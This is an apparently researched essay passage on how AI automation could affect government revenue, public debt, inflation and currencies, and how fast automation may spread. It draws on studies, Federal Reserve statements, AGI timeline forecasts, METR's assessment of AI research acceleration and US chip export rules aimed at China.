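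Even a central bank that lends in its own currency can be unable to control inflation. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, raising interest rates by three percentage points eventually adds 3 percent of GDP to the government's yearly interest bill. If the government can't cover this with taxes, it borrows more. Lenders may then start to expect fiscal dominance, in which the central bank keeps rates low to help the government manage its debt instead of raising them to control inflation, and that expectation can become self-fulfilling.

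High public debt does not necessarily lead to currency collapse. Japan's gross public debt has exceeded 200 percent of GDP for over a decade without anything like hyperinflation, largely because Japan borrows in yen from its own savers. Governments that destroyed their currencies in the past had usually lost much of their ability to collect taxes, or much of their economy's output. With automation, the output and income would still exist, so whether a rich country's currency collapsed would depend mostly on whether its government could tax that income.

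### How exports of office work could lead to a sudden stop

The danger is greater for a country that loses export earnings to automation abroad. Call centres and other outsourced office work earned the Philippines about 38 billion dollars in 2024, roughly 8 percent of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people. The industry was still growing, but much of its work is answering customers, processing forms and keeping accounts, which foreign clients could give to AI agents.

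Suppose these earnings fell by half, a loss of 19 billion dollars a year. Former call centre workers would buy fewer imported goods, which might save 5 billion. In 2024 the country's current account deficit, the amount by which its foreign payments exceeded its foreign earnings, was about 17.5 billion dollars. These changes would raise it to about 31.5 billion, or 7 percent of GDP, and foreigners would have to lend or invest that much every year to cover it.

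Lenders who saw the industry shrinking might refuse to lend well before half the earnings had gone. The central bank held reserves of about 106 billion dollars at the end of 2024, enough to cover the gap for about three years. The reserves would run out much sooner if foreign loans fell due and Filipinos also began to buy dollars. After that the peso would have to fall until the country could pay for its imports from what it earned.

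The public debt was about 60 percent of GDP, about a third of it in foreign currency. If the peso lost 30 percent of its value against the dollar, each dollar would cost 43 percent more, and the foreign part of the debt would rise from about 20 to 29 percent of GDP. At the same time, the government would lose taxes from some of the country's better-paid workers. The central bank could raise interest rates to support the peso, which would deepen the recession, or lend to the government and let inflation rise.

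The Philippines would probably suffer a severe recession and a much weaker peso before it suffered a currency collapse. It borrows mostly in pesos, and Filipinos working abroad sent home about $34 billion in 2024. Such remittances would be worth more in pesos after the currency fell. A country with small reserves and debt mostly in foreign currencies would be in much more danger.

The usual recovery from a sudden stop might also fail. A fall in the currency normally makes a country's workers cheaper for foreign customers, so exports rise again. But if a call centre worker costs a client $10 an hour and an AI agent does the same work for $1, halving the value of the peso only cuts the worker's cost to about $5. The country would need to find other exports, which can take many years.

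Low-wage manufacturing is similarly exposed to automation. Clothing makes up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's goods exports, and foreign brands buy it there mainly because labour is cheap. Robots have trouble handling soft fabric, so call centres will probably face competition from automation sooner than garment factories will.

### Whether taxes can follow income to capital

The main objection to the pessimistic view is that governments can change whom they tax. In the example where the labour share fell from 60 to 30 percent, revenue dropped from 24 to 19.5 percent of GDP. Raising the tax rate on owners from 15 to about 21 percent would recover the lost revenue. If the labour share fell to 10 percent, a rate of about 23 percent would be enough. The rate needn't rise much because the income workers lose becomes part of the owners' tax base.

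The gains from automation are harder to tax than a simple calculation implies. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that most of the tax burden will have to move away from labour, but that AI companies that reinvest their surplus may show little taxable profit. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they therefore favour relying more on consumption taxes at first. These taxes reach owners when they spend their profits and don't discourage them from building more machines.

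The disadvantage of a consumption tax is that owners who reinvest most of their income pay little for now. Suppose people consume 80 of a GDP of 100 and invest 20. A government that wants revenue of 24 must take 30 percent of consumer spending. If automation makes investment so profitable that people consume only 60, the government must take 40 percent. Raising the rate that much would be politically difficult, especially if many consumers were out of work.

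Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxing human consumption might then raise too little revenue, so they examine how a government could tax the AGI systems. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taxing more today leaves less to grow and be taxed later, so the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

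Governments can tax some kinds of income much more heavily without discouraging production. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of the paper, describes the paper's main efficiency principle as sparing the normal return on investment while heavily taxing income from assets in fixed supply. Examples include unimproved land, radio spectrum rights and unique datasets. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. If automation sends much of national income to landowners, a government could raise a lot of money from a land tax, although landowners would fight it.

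Capital mobility makes all of this harder, though economists disagree about how much. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the economist Spencer Bastani says that if capital were taxed enough to offset a large fall in the labour share, it would flee unless countries coordinated globally, which he doesn't expect. The tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider replies that coordination isn't necessary. They may both be partly right, since some capital moves more easily than the rest. A company can assign its patents to a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork, but it can't easily move a data centre with its own power supply. Consumption taxes are harder still to escape, because an owner of capital would have to live and spend somewhere else.

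Mobility matters more for a country that imports its AI. If an American company's software replaces Filipino call centre workers, the profits arise mainly in the United States, so a higher Philippine profit tax would collect little of them. The Philippines could tax AI services that its residents buy, but many of the replaced workers served American customers, whose purchases this tax would not cover. The American government could make up for lost wage taxes by taxing AI companies, but the Philippine government would have lost the income altogether.

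Governments could instead own shares in AI companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* describes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. Dynan and colleagues note that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but have little reason to hide profits from their shareholders, so a government might collect more from shares than from a similar tax. But if it borrowed to buy the shares and their price fell, it would still owe the full debt.

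Changing the tax system in time may be harder than solving any technical problem. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists major changes in public finance that followed economic shifts, including the modern income tax and the value-added tax, and says they sometimes came late. People who have just become much richer may also use their money to block a new tax. The United States passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, when its debt was already high.

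The debt equation gives a rough estimate of how much delay would add to the debt. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, interest at 4 percent and growth at 2 percent, an uncorrected revenue loss of 4.5 percent of GDP would raise debt to about 123 percent in five years and 149 percent in ten. A rich country that borrows in its own currency could probably sustain either level, provided that lenders believed it would eventually impose the tax. A government that owed dollars and was losing its main export industry couldn't count on having five years, because lenders can withdraw their money within weeks.

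## The view that automation strengthens public finances and currencies

Optimists point out that automation produces more goods, which holds prices down, and more income, which the government can tax. The budget studies that worry pessimists partly support this view, since Dynan and colleagues project lower American debt with AI than without it.

Automation could also reduce government spending. Governments employ many people to process claims, check tax returns and keep records, and AI might do much of this work far more cheaply. Some benefits also depend on wages. In the United States, a new retiree's public pension reflects average pay, so if pay grows more slowly than the economy, spending on new pensions shrinks relative to GDP. Retirees would probably demand a larger share, but any increase would start from a lower level of spending.

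### How much growth would make up for lost revenue

In the earlier debt example, with interest at 4 percent and growth at 2 percent, a primary surplus of about 2 percent of GDP holds debt steady at 100 percent of GDP. Losing revenue worth 1.6 percent of GDP, the worst case reported in RAND's study, would cut the surplus to about 0.4 percent. The debt ratio would still hold steady if growth rose by a little over 1.6 points, to about 3.6 percent.

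Growth helps more when the debt is larger. A government that owes 200 percent of GDP needs about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth to make up for the same loss, while one that owes 50 percent needs about 3.3.

All of this assumes that interest rates stay the same. If they also rise by 1.6 points, the ratio grows almost as fast as it would have without the extra growth. In the textbook formula from the previous section, the outcome depends on θ, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, real interest rates rise by as much as expected growth in consumption per person, which cancels the benefit. If it is 0.5, half the benefit remains, and if it is 2, faster growth makes the debt harder to carry. Economists often use values between 1 and 2, which weakens the optimistic case.

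Government bonds don't follow the formula closely, though. Investors accept low interest on them because they are safe and easy to sell, and for much of the period since 1945 the US economy's growth rate was higher than the interest rate on government debt. If most of the income from automation goes to rich people who save a lot of it, their savings will also hold rates down. Concentrated income could therefore make government borrowing cheaper even as it reduces tax revenue.

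If growth and interest rates rise together, instead of rates rising first, the government also gains for a while because its old bonds keep their old rates. If it refinances a fifth of its debt each year, a simultaneous 1.6-point rise in both would leave debt roughly 4 or 5 percent of GDP lower after five years.

### Whether the United States can grow out of its debt

At a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the world was awash in debt and that growth was the only way out. *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from September 2026, examined this claim. Its host, Rebecca Patterson, put the US primary deficit at about 2.6 percent of GDP, the real interest rate at 1.4 percent and growth at about 2 percent. Because the debt is about as large as GDP, growth has to exceed the interest rate by about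 2.6 percentage points to keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady. Growth would therefore have to double to 4 percent and stay there for a decade.

Her guest, Natasha Sarin, a law professor and co-founder of the Yale Budget Lab, doubts this is realistic. She said economists' moderate forecast for AI is productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade, up from about 1.8 percent in the last one and similar to growth in the decade after the internet revolution. Changing the path of the debt would take GDP growth of more than 4 percent, which only very optimistic technologists expect. GDP also depends on the number of workers, and Patterson noted that most forecasters expect American growth to slow because an ageing population and lower immigration are limiting the workforce. The only exception she found was the White House's Council of Economic Advisers.

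With Patterson's figures, debt reaches about 120 percent of GDP in ten years if nothing changes. If growth were 0.7 percentage points higher, which is the productivity gain in Sarin's moderate case, and interest rates stayed the same, debt would reach about 113 percent instead, but it would still be growing faster than the economy.

Sarin's argument is convincing if the next decade goes as most economists expect, but their forecasts don't include automated production. If growth reached 15 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the debt ratio would fall as long as the real interest rate stayed below about 12 percent. Even with a further revenue loss of 1.6 percent of GDP, the ratio would fall at any real rate below about 10 percent. A shortage of workers would also matter much less if machines could do most jobs. Bessent's claim is therefore a poor basis for a budget today, but it could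 be right about a fully automated economy.

### Warsh's argument that AI lowers inflation

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in May 2026, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI holds prices down. In a Wall Street Journal article in late 2025, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in Hetzel 2026, *Reforming the Federal Reserve*). He rejected the idea that fast growth and high pay cause inflation, and blamed governments that spend and print too much money. On this view, a more productive economy can grow faster without inflation, so the central bank can keep interest rates lower, which would also reduce the government's interest bill.

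Hunstad of the asset manager Northern Trust suggests in Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) that AI will control inflation more effectively than any central bank can.

So far inflation has risen. American consumer prices were 3.7 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and that month the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). AI isn't the only cause, since the war with Iran had driven up oil prices. But Warsh, the Fed chair, told a conference in Bangkok in October that AI was affecting demand before supply, and that the path to greater wealth would probably be "very bumpy".

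Fed chairman Kevin Warsh still expects AI to make the United States richer. In November he said that it could help generate ideas faster and keep growth well above its long-run average. He didn't mention inflation, although it had just accelerated and many of his colleagues had signalled support for further rate increases (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026). In the same speech, he described several scenarios that his staff are studying. In the favourable one, workers and owners of capital share the gains and the country stays near full employment (Pringle, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, 2026). That would also be the best outcome for tax revenue, because governments could keep taxing wages. In other scenarios, automation raises unemployment or returns on AI investment disappoint.

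Other officials at the Federal Reserve dispute the timing more than the eventual effect. In Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), Alberto Musalem calls it risky to rely on future productivity to solve today's inflation. Lisa Cook says that companies have announced about 1.5 trillion dollars of data centre investment, and that the resulting demand is already raising the prices of chips, software, construction labour, electricity and water.

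It is also hard to tell whether AI has raised productivity yet. Output per hour grew by about 2.4 percent a year over the three years to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s, but the increase began before most companies had adopted AI. Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses both workers and equipment, grew by 1.11 percent a year from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the end of 2025, below its historical average of 1.23 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026).

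Hetzel also warns that central banks could cause inflation if they cut interest rates in response to unemployment caused by AI. They usually cut rates when unemployment rises because it normally means that people are spending too little. If AI replaces workers while output keeps growing, higher unemployment would not be a sign of too little spending. Hetzel thinks that rate cuts caused inflation in this way after the pandemic.

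### Why demand can rise before supply

A family that learns its income will rise by 10 percent in two years may borrow to buy a car now. Similarly, a company that expects AI to make it more profitable may start building a data centre now. Both purchases require steel, electricity and workers before the family or the company produces anything extra. If many families and companies do this at once, demand exceeds what the economy can make and prices rise. Rising share prices add to the effect because shareholders feel richer and spend more.

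Economists at the St. Louis Fed used a standard model of the American economy to study what happens when people come to expect much higher productivity in a year. Spending and inflation rise at once, and the central bank raises interest rates. If the gains arrive on time, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back and the central bank can cut rates. If they don't arrive, spending and investment drop sharply but inflation stays high for some time.

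In the model, if the central bank keeps interest rates constant throughout, inflation jumps further at first and remains above target even after the productivity gains arrive, because a more productive economy needs higher interest rates to keep spending in line with supply. A central bank under fiscal dominance would be in roughly this position. Optimism about AI is therefore more dangerous for a currency when the government already owes too much.

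AI's effect on inflation also depends on whether people expect the productivity gains. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, AI lowers inflation at first if nobody expects the gains, but raises it immediately if everybody does. Nearly all investors must know about AI by now, so the second case seems closer to reality, although people may still be underestimating the size of the gains.

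*Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?* (Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro, 2026), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, compares several ways in which productivity could rise by 10 percent. A temporary rise in the productivity of services sold only domestically, such as haircuts, lowers inflation. A permanent rise that happens all at once has little effect on inflation, because people immediately spend more. A gradual, permanent rise increases inflation, because people start spending more before most of the gains arrive.

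The effects of sudden and gradual productivity gains are reversed for internationally traded goods and services. World markets largely set their prices, so a sudden gain mainly raises wages. Workers spend the extra pay on local services, and the prices of those services rise because they have become no easier to provide. A gradual gain lowers inflation because the currency strengthens in anticipation and makes imports cheaper. AI will probably spread gradually and affect both traded and local work, so a country that exports AI software might see childcare become more expensive even as imports become cheaper.

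These are small changes compared with a currency collapse. A survey of economists reported in GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed pick faces skepticism over AI driven growth* (2026) also suggests that AI's effect on inflation will be modest. Only 13 percent expected AI to lower inflation by more than 0.2 percentage points, and only 4 percent expected it to raise inflation by at least 0.5 points.

### The IMF's two scenarios

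The models above assume a fairly ordinary rise in productivity. Participants in the IMF workshop described in the previous section considered something closer to automated production. About 50 people discussed two scenarios. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s. These dates come from the heads of leading AI companies and are much earlier than most economists expect. The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt the technology.

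| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Regulation, licensing rules and public resistance slow adoption. In 2027 investors lose confidence in AI firms' forecasts. | Governments impose few limits. Robots build more robots, and a few large firms dominate AI. |
| Growth | Higher, but very uneven between industries | Higher still, with more investment |
| Inflation | Uncertain | Uncertain, with stronger pressures in both directions |
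| Financial stability | Indebted AI firms get into trouble | Job losses cause loan defaults and bank losses |

The participants couldn't agree on whether inflation would rise or fall because automation affects demand in two ways. High returns encourage firms to invest more, but people who lose their jobs buy less. In the runaway scenario, a central bank would also struggle to tell which effect was stronger. Central banks normally use unemployment to judge whether an economy is close to its limits, but it would be a poor guide once machines did most of the work.

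Barhoumi and colleagues give no figures for growth or inflation. Their results are the participants' judgments, made on the assumption that governments didn't change their policies. These results help identify risks but can't show how likely each one is. The main problem they raise for the optimistic view is that the financial system could be in trouble before the gains arrive. For example, banks that lent to office workers could lose money while the profits from automation went to other people.

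### Falling prices and debt

If supply eventually grows much faster than demand, prices could fall. Deflation is the opposite of currency collapse, since money buys more each year, but it hurts people who owe fixed sums. A household that earns 50,000 dollars a year and pays only the interest on a debt of 200,000 owes 4 times its income. If prices and wages fall by 3 percent a year, after ten years it earns about 37,000 and owes 5.4 times its income. In 1933 the economist Irving Fisher described how debt can make deflation worse. Debtors sell property and spend less to repay their loans, which makes prices fall further and the remaining debts harder to repay.

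Deflation caused by automation would be less harmful on average because incomes could still rise. If output grows by 10 percent while prices fall by 3 percent, total income in dollars rises by almost 7 percent, and the average debt becomes easier to repay. But someone who loses their job to AI still owes the same mortgage and has less income to repay it.

A central bank that issues its own money can prevent this kind of deflation. Suppose people want to hold money in proportion to what they spend. If output grows by 10 percent and the money supply doesn't change, prices fall by about 9 percent. If the central bank creates 12 percent more money, prices rise by about 2 percent instead. It usually creates money by buying bonds, which also lowers interest rates.

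Buying bonds with new money works less well when interest rates are already near zero, because the sellers of the bonds may just keep the money. Japan's prices stagnated or fell slightly for years despite enormous bond purchases. When bond purchases fail to raise spending, the government can give the new money to households, who are more likely to spend it. Rapid automation might also keep interest rates above zero. If the real rate is 5 percent and prices are falling by 3 percent, lenders still charge about 2 percent, so the central bank has some room to cut.

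Faster growth also lets a government raise more revenue by issuing money without raising inflation. Suppose people hold money worth 10 percent of a year's national income, as they did at the start of the earlier hyperinflation example. At 2 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, the government can raise about 0.4 percent of GDP a year this way. At 10 percent growth and the same inflation, it can raise about 1.1 percent, because people want to hold more money as they get richer. The extra revenue would replace almost half of the 1.6 percent of GDP lost in RAND's worst case.

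Countries that don't control their own money can't do this. Ecuador, for example, uses the US dollar, and many large economies tied their currencies to gold during the deflation of 1873 to 1896.

### Why some currencies could weaken

The optimistic case is strongest for countries that make AI or the equipment it needs. In July, Warsh called the United States a likely "big winner in the medium-term" (The Pulse of NH, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race*, 2026). Barhoumi and colleagues expect growth to rise in poorer countries too, but by less, because they have weaker infrastructure and fewer means of putting AI to use. In the runaway scenario, countries without reliable energy or clear regulation also lose investment to those that have them.

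Trade already shows a similar division. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have gained because the prices of their AI-related exports have risen faster than those of their imports, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Countries that import a lot of equipment for data centres have tended to lose. Even the countries that gained may depend on very few companies. Five firms earned 43 percent of South Korea's export income in early 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

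If American companies sold most of the world's AI, the dollar would probably rise. Foreign customers would need dollars to pay for AI services, foreign investors would need them to buy AI shares, and higher American interest rates would attract savings from abroad. Other governments' dollar debts would then grow when measured in their own currencies, as in the Philippine example. Imports would also become more expensive in those countries, so their inflation could rise while automation lowered prices in the United States.

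Digital money could make a weak currency fall faster. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that digital currencies pegged to major currencies could weaken monetary policy in small, open economies. If people can move their savings into digital dollars on a phone, they will hold less local money as soon as it starts to lose value.

A stronger dollar doesn't have to cause a crisis elsewhere. Countries that export copper or energy could earn more from the AI boom, and cheap AI services could make farms, clinics and small firms more productive even in countries that produce no AI. A government with large reserves and little foreign debt could let its currency fall and wait for these gains.

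## How fast and how evenly automation is spreading

War and currency collapse are both most likely when production automates quickly and in only one of the rival countries. If the shift is slow and rivals share it, they have time to bargain, and governments have time to change their taxes. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise expects AI's influence on geopolitics to depend on how the technology develops.

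Automation can spread quickly but evenly, or slowly but unevenly. If the United States and China both automated within two years, their relative power might hardly change, but both governments could lose revenue from wage taxes before they had replaced it. If only one of them automated, over thirty years, its government could adjust its budget, and its rival might decline slowly enough for concessions to keep the peace.

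People who expect rapid automation mostly point to what AI can do, while people who expect slow automation point to how little production it has taken over. Both are right about the present, but they disagree about how long it will take to turn AI's capabilities into automated production.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast industry could grow once AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, assuming no other new technology. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that robots needn't be expensive. A robot that cost 30,000 dollars and worked around the clock, replacing labour that cost 30 dollars an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

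His estimate uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The American government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which industry can make for itself. He then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. In simplified form, the growth rate g has to satisfy

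x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists each industry's yearly output, A gives the materials and energy used up per unit of output, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment and buildings that production requires.

Suppose the factories and robots in a single industry cost 100 to build and make goods worth 150 a year. Of that, 40 goes to materials and energy and 10 to replacing worn-out machines. The remaining 100 pays for a second set of factories and robots, so output doubles in a year. If each set cost 200 to build, output would grow by 50 percent a year and double in about 1.7 years.

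Using the real tables, Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths, because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Most of the rest replaces what has worn out. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change the doubling time. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth more, bringing the doubling time closer to two years.

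The first doubling would take longer, because autonomous robots and the machine tools to build more are scarce today. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. During the build-out, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might hire more people.

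This slow start matters for the balance of power. Binder warns that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, but that is true only after yearly doubling has begun. If two countries started out equal and production in each followed his path for electricity, then doubled every year, a country that began two years before its rival would produce about 1.4 times as much after four years, twice as much after six and four times as much after eight. The rival would have years to catch up, but it would also see the gap growing during that time.

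Binder's answers to two common objections are less convincing than his calculation. He says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks, but a bookkeeper can't quickly become a high-voltage electrician. And if a project is waiting for a planning permit, more workers won't help.

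He also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will ever happen, but for war and public debt, a few years can decide the outcome. In the model of preventive war described earlier, the same loss of power led to an attack if it happened over five years but not if it happened over six.

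### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Binder's calculation begins when AGI exists, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems weren't close to it. Some forecasters who work with the AI Futures Project now expect it very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This roughly means that an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

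Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an assessment by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Their simplest extrapolation of recent progress now has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in the second half of 2027, while one based on how much staff say AI helps them has it arriving in mid-2028.

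Dates like these change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The large revision in November relies heavily on evidence from one company. It may still be right, but another report could move the date again in either direction.

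The milestones also concern research and office work, so a country could pass all of them and still be far from automated production.

### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how fast society changes. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to pass clinical trials that take years.

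Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. Making discovery ten times as fast reduces the total from 12 years to 8.4. Getting much below that requires changing the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work on this, for instance by finding out what prevents regulators from relying more on simulated tests. Their view therefore allows for rapid change in any industry that reforms itself.

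In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Much of the physical economy fits that description, including power grids, hospitals and chemical plants. Warehouses and many factories fit it less well, because their owners can fence off the robots and accept some broken goods.

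Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to automating its own research. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks that a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve, so these first results are evidence about AI in 2026 but only weak evidence about AI in 2028.

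In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools, electricity or computing, raises national power mainly through its gradual spread across many industries. The usual explanation is that a country gains power by inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, helped by machine-made interchangeable parts and a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who knew how to use them. In a paper on international security, OpenAI similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons.

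If Ding is right, being first to build AGI gives a country less of an advantage than most talk of a race implies. A rival could copy or buy the technology and still win the longer contest to use it. That would make the sudden loss of power that the preventive-war argument assumes less likely.

AGI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it would be able to do the engineering needed to adopt it. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories needed engineers to redesign them, and engineers took years to train. Binder expects the spread of AGI to be more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of cars or trains. That would remove the shortage of skills, which is the part of adoption Ding emphasises most. Managers would still need to approve the changes, suppliers would need to deliver the machines and regulators would need to allow them.

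### What the measurements show

The measurements that best support the view that automation is spreading fast are those of AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

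Scores for Anthropic's models on the benchmark behind the estimate have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The benchmark may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to such tests. Until the reason for the difference is known, the acceleration at Anthropic is a poor guide to the whole industry.

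Outsiders can't easily check how fast AI is improving either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A foreign government trying to judge the pace of American AI progress would have even less information and would have to guess.

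More AI-written code also doesn't bring a proportional increase in research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and METR (2026) examined what this implies for total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the two halves of the job combine in the way economists often assume, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. METR's models all give a multiple above two if a line of code is as useful as before.

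In production data, by contrast, AI's effects on American productivity and employment still appeared small in the middle of 2026, as earlier sections reported. Many companies use AI, but not extensively. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND essay (Jackson 2026), cites a 2026 survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately. The share among all firms must be lower. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI tools in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world. The figure was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore. As Ding would expect, the country that builds most of the leading models doesn't have the highest rate of use. However, these figures include personal uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, that don't automate any production.

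Most factory robots are arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, with about 295,000 installed in China and about 34,000 in the United States. China now has more than two million in operation, the most of any country, but it also has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers, so its production is still a long way from automated.

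### The gap between the United States and China

Jackson describes the competition as five separate races, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. Countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI throughout their economies, dominate the world market for AI, and use it in their armed forces and intelligence services. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster, which countries should avoid.

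He borrows Ding's idea that inventing advanced AI is a sprint and using it is a marathon, and adds that accidents slow countries down. Suppose the first country to adopt advanced AI gains 10 units a year from it but loses 4 to accidents and misuse. A rival that starts two years later also gains 10 a year but loses only 1. Six years after the first country starts, both have accumulated 36 units, and from then on the rival is ahead. A careful follower could therefore overtake a careless leader, but only if the leader hadn't used its first years to gain a permanent advantage.

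The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a compatible conclusion in *Superpowers and AGI*: AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to apply AGI cost-effectively.

The American lead in models is small. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave 55 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that this put it ahead of the leading models from OpenAI and Google, which scored 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. American companies have since released better models and have stronger ones they haven't released, so the real gap is probably some months. Theft could narrow it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too.

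The United States is trying to widen the gap by restricting access to chips, though its policy has been inconsistent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that a January 2026 rule made it easier to sell China some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that these sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips with its own. It also describes renting chips in foreign data centres as the easiest way around the controls.

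The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 should stop Chinese and other restricted customers from evading the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

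The threshold is 12 million on an American measure of processing performance, roughly the combined rating of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Leading developers train models on more than 100,000 chips, so the rule covers far more than the largest projects. A company can't avoid it by splitting the work among linked data centres. Companies that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

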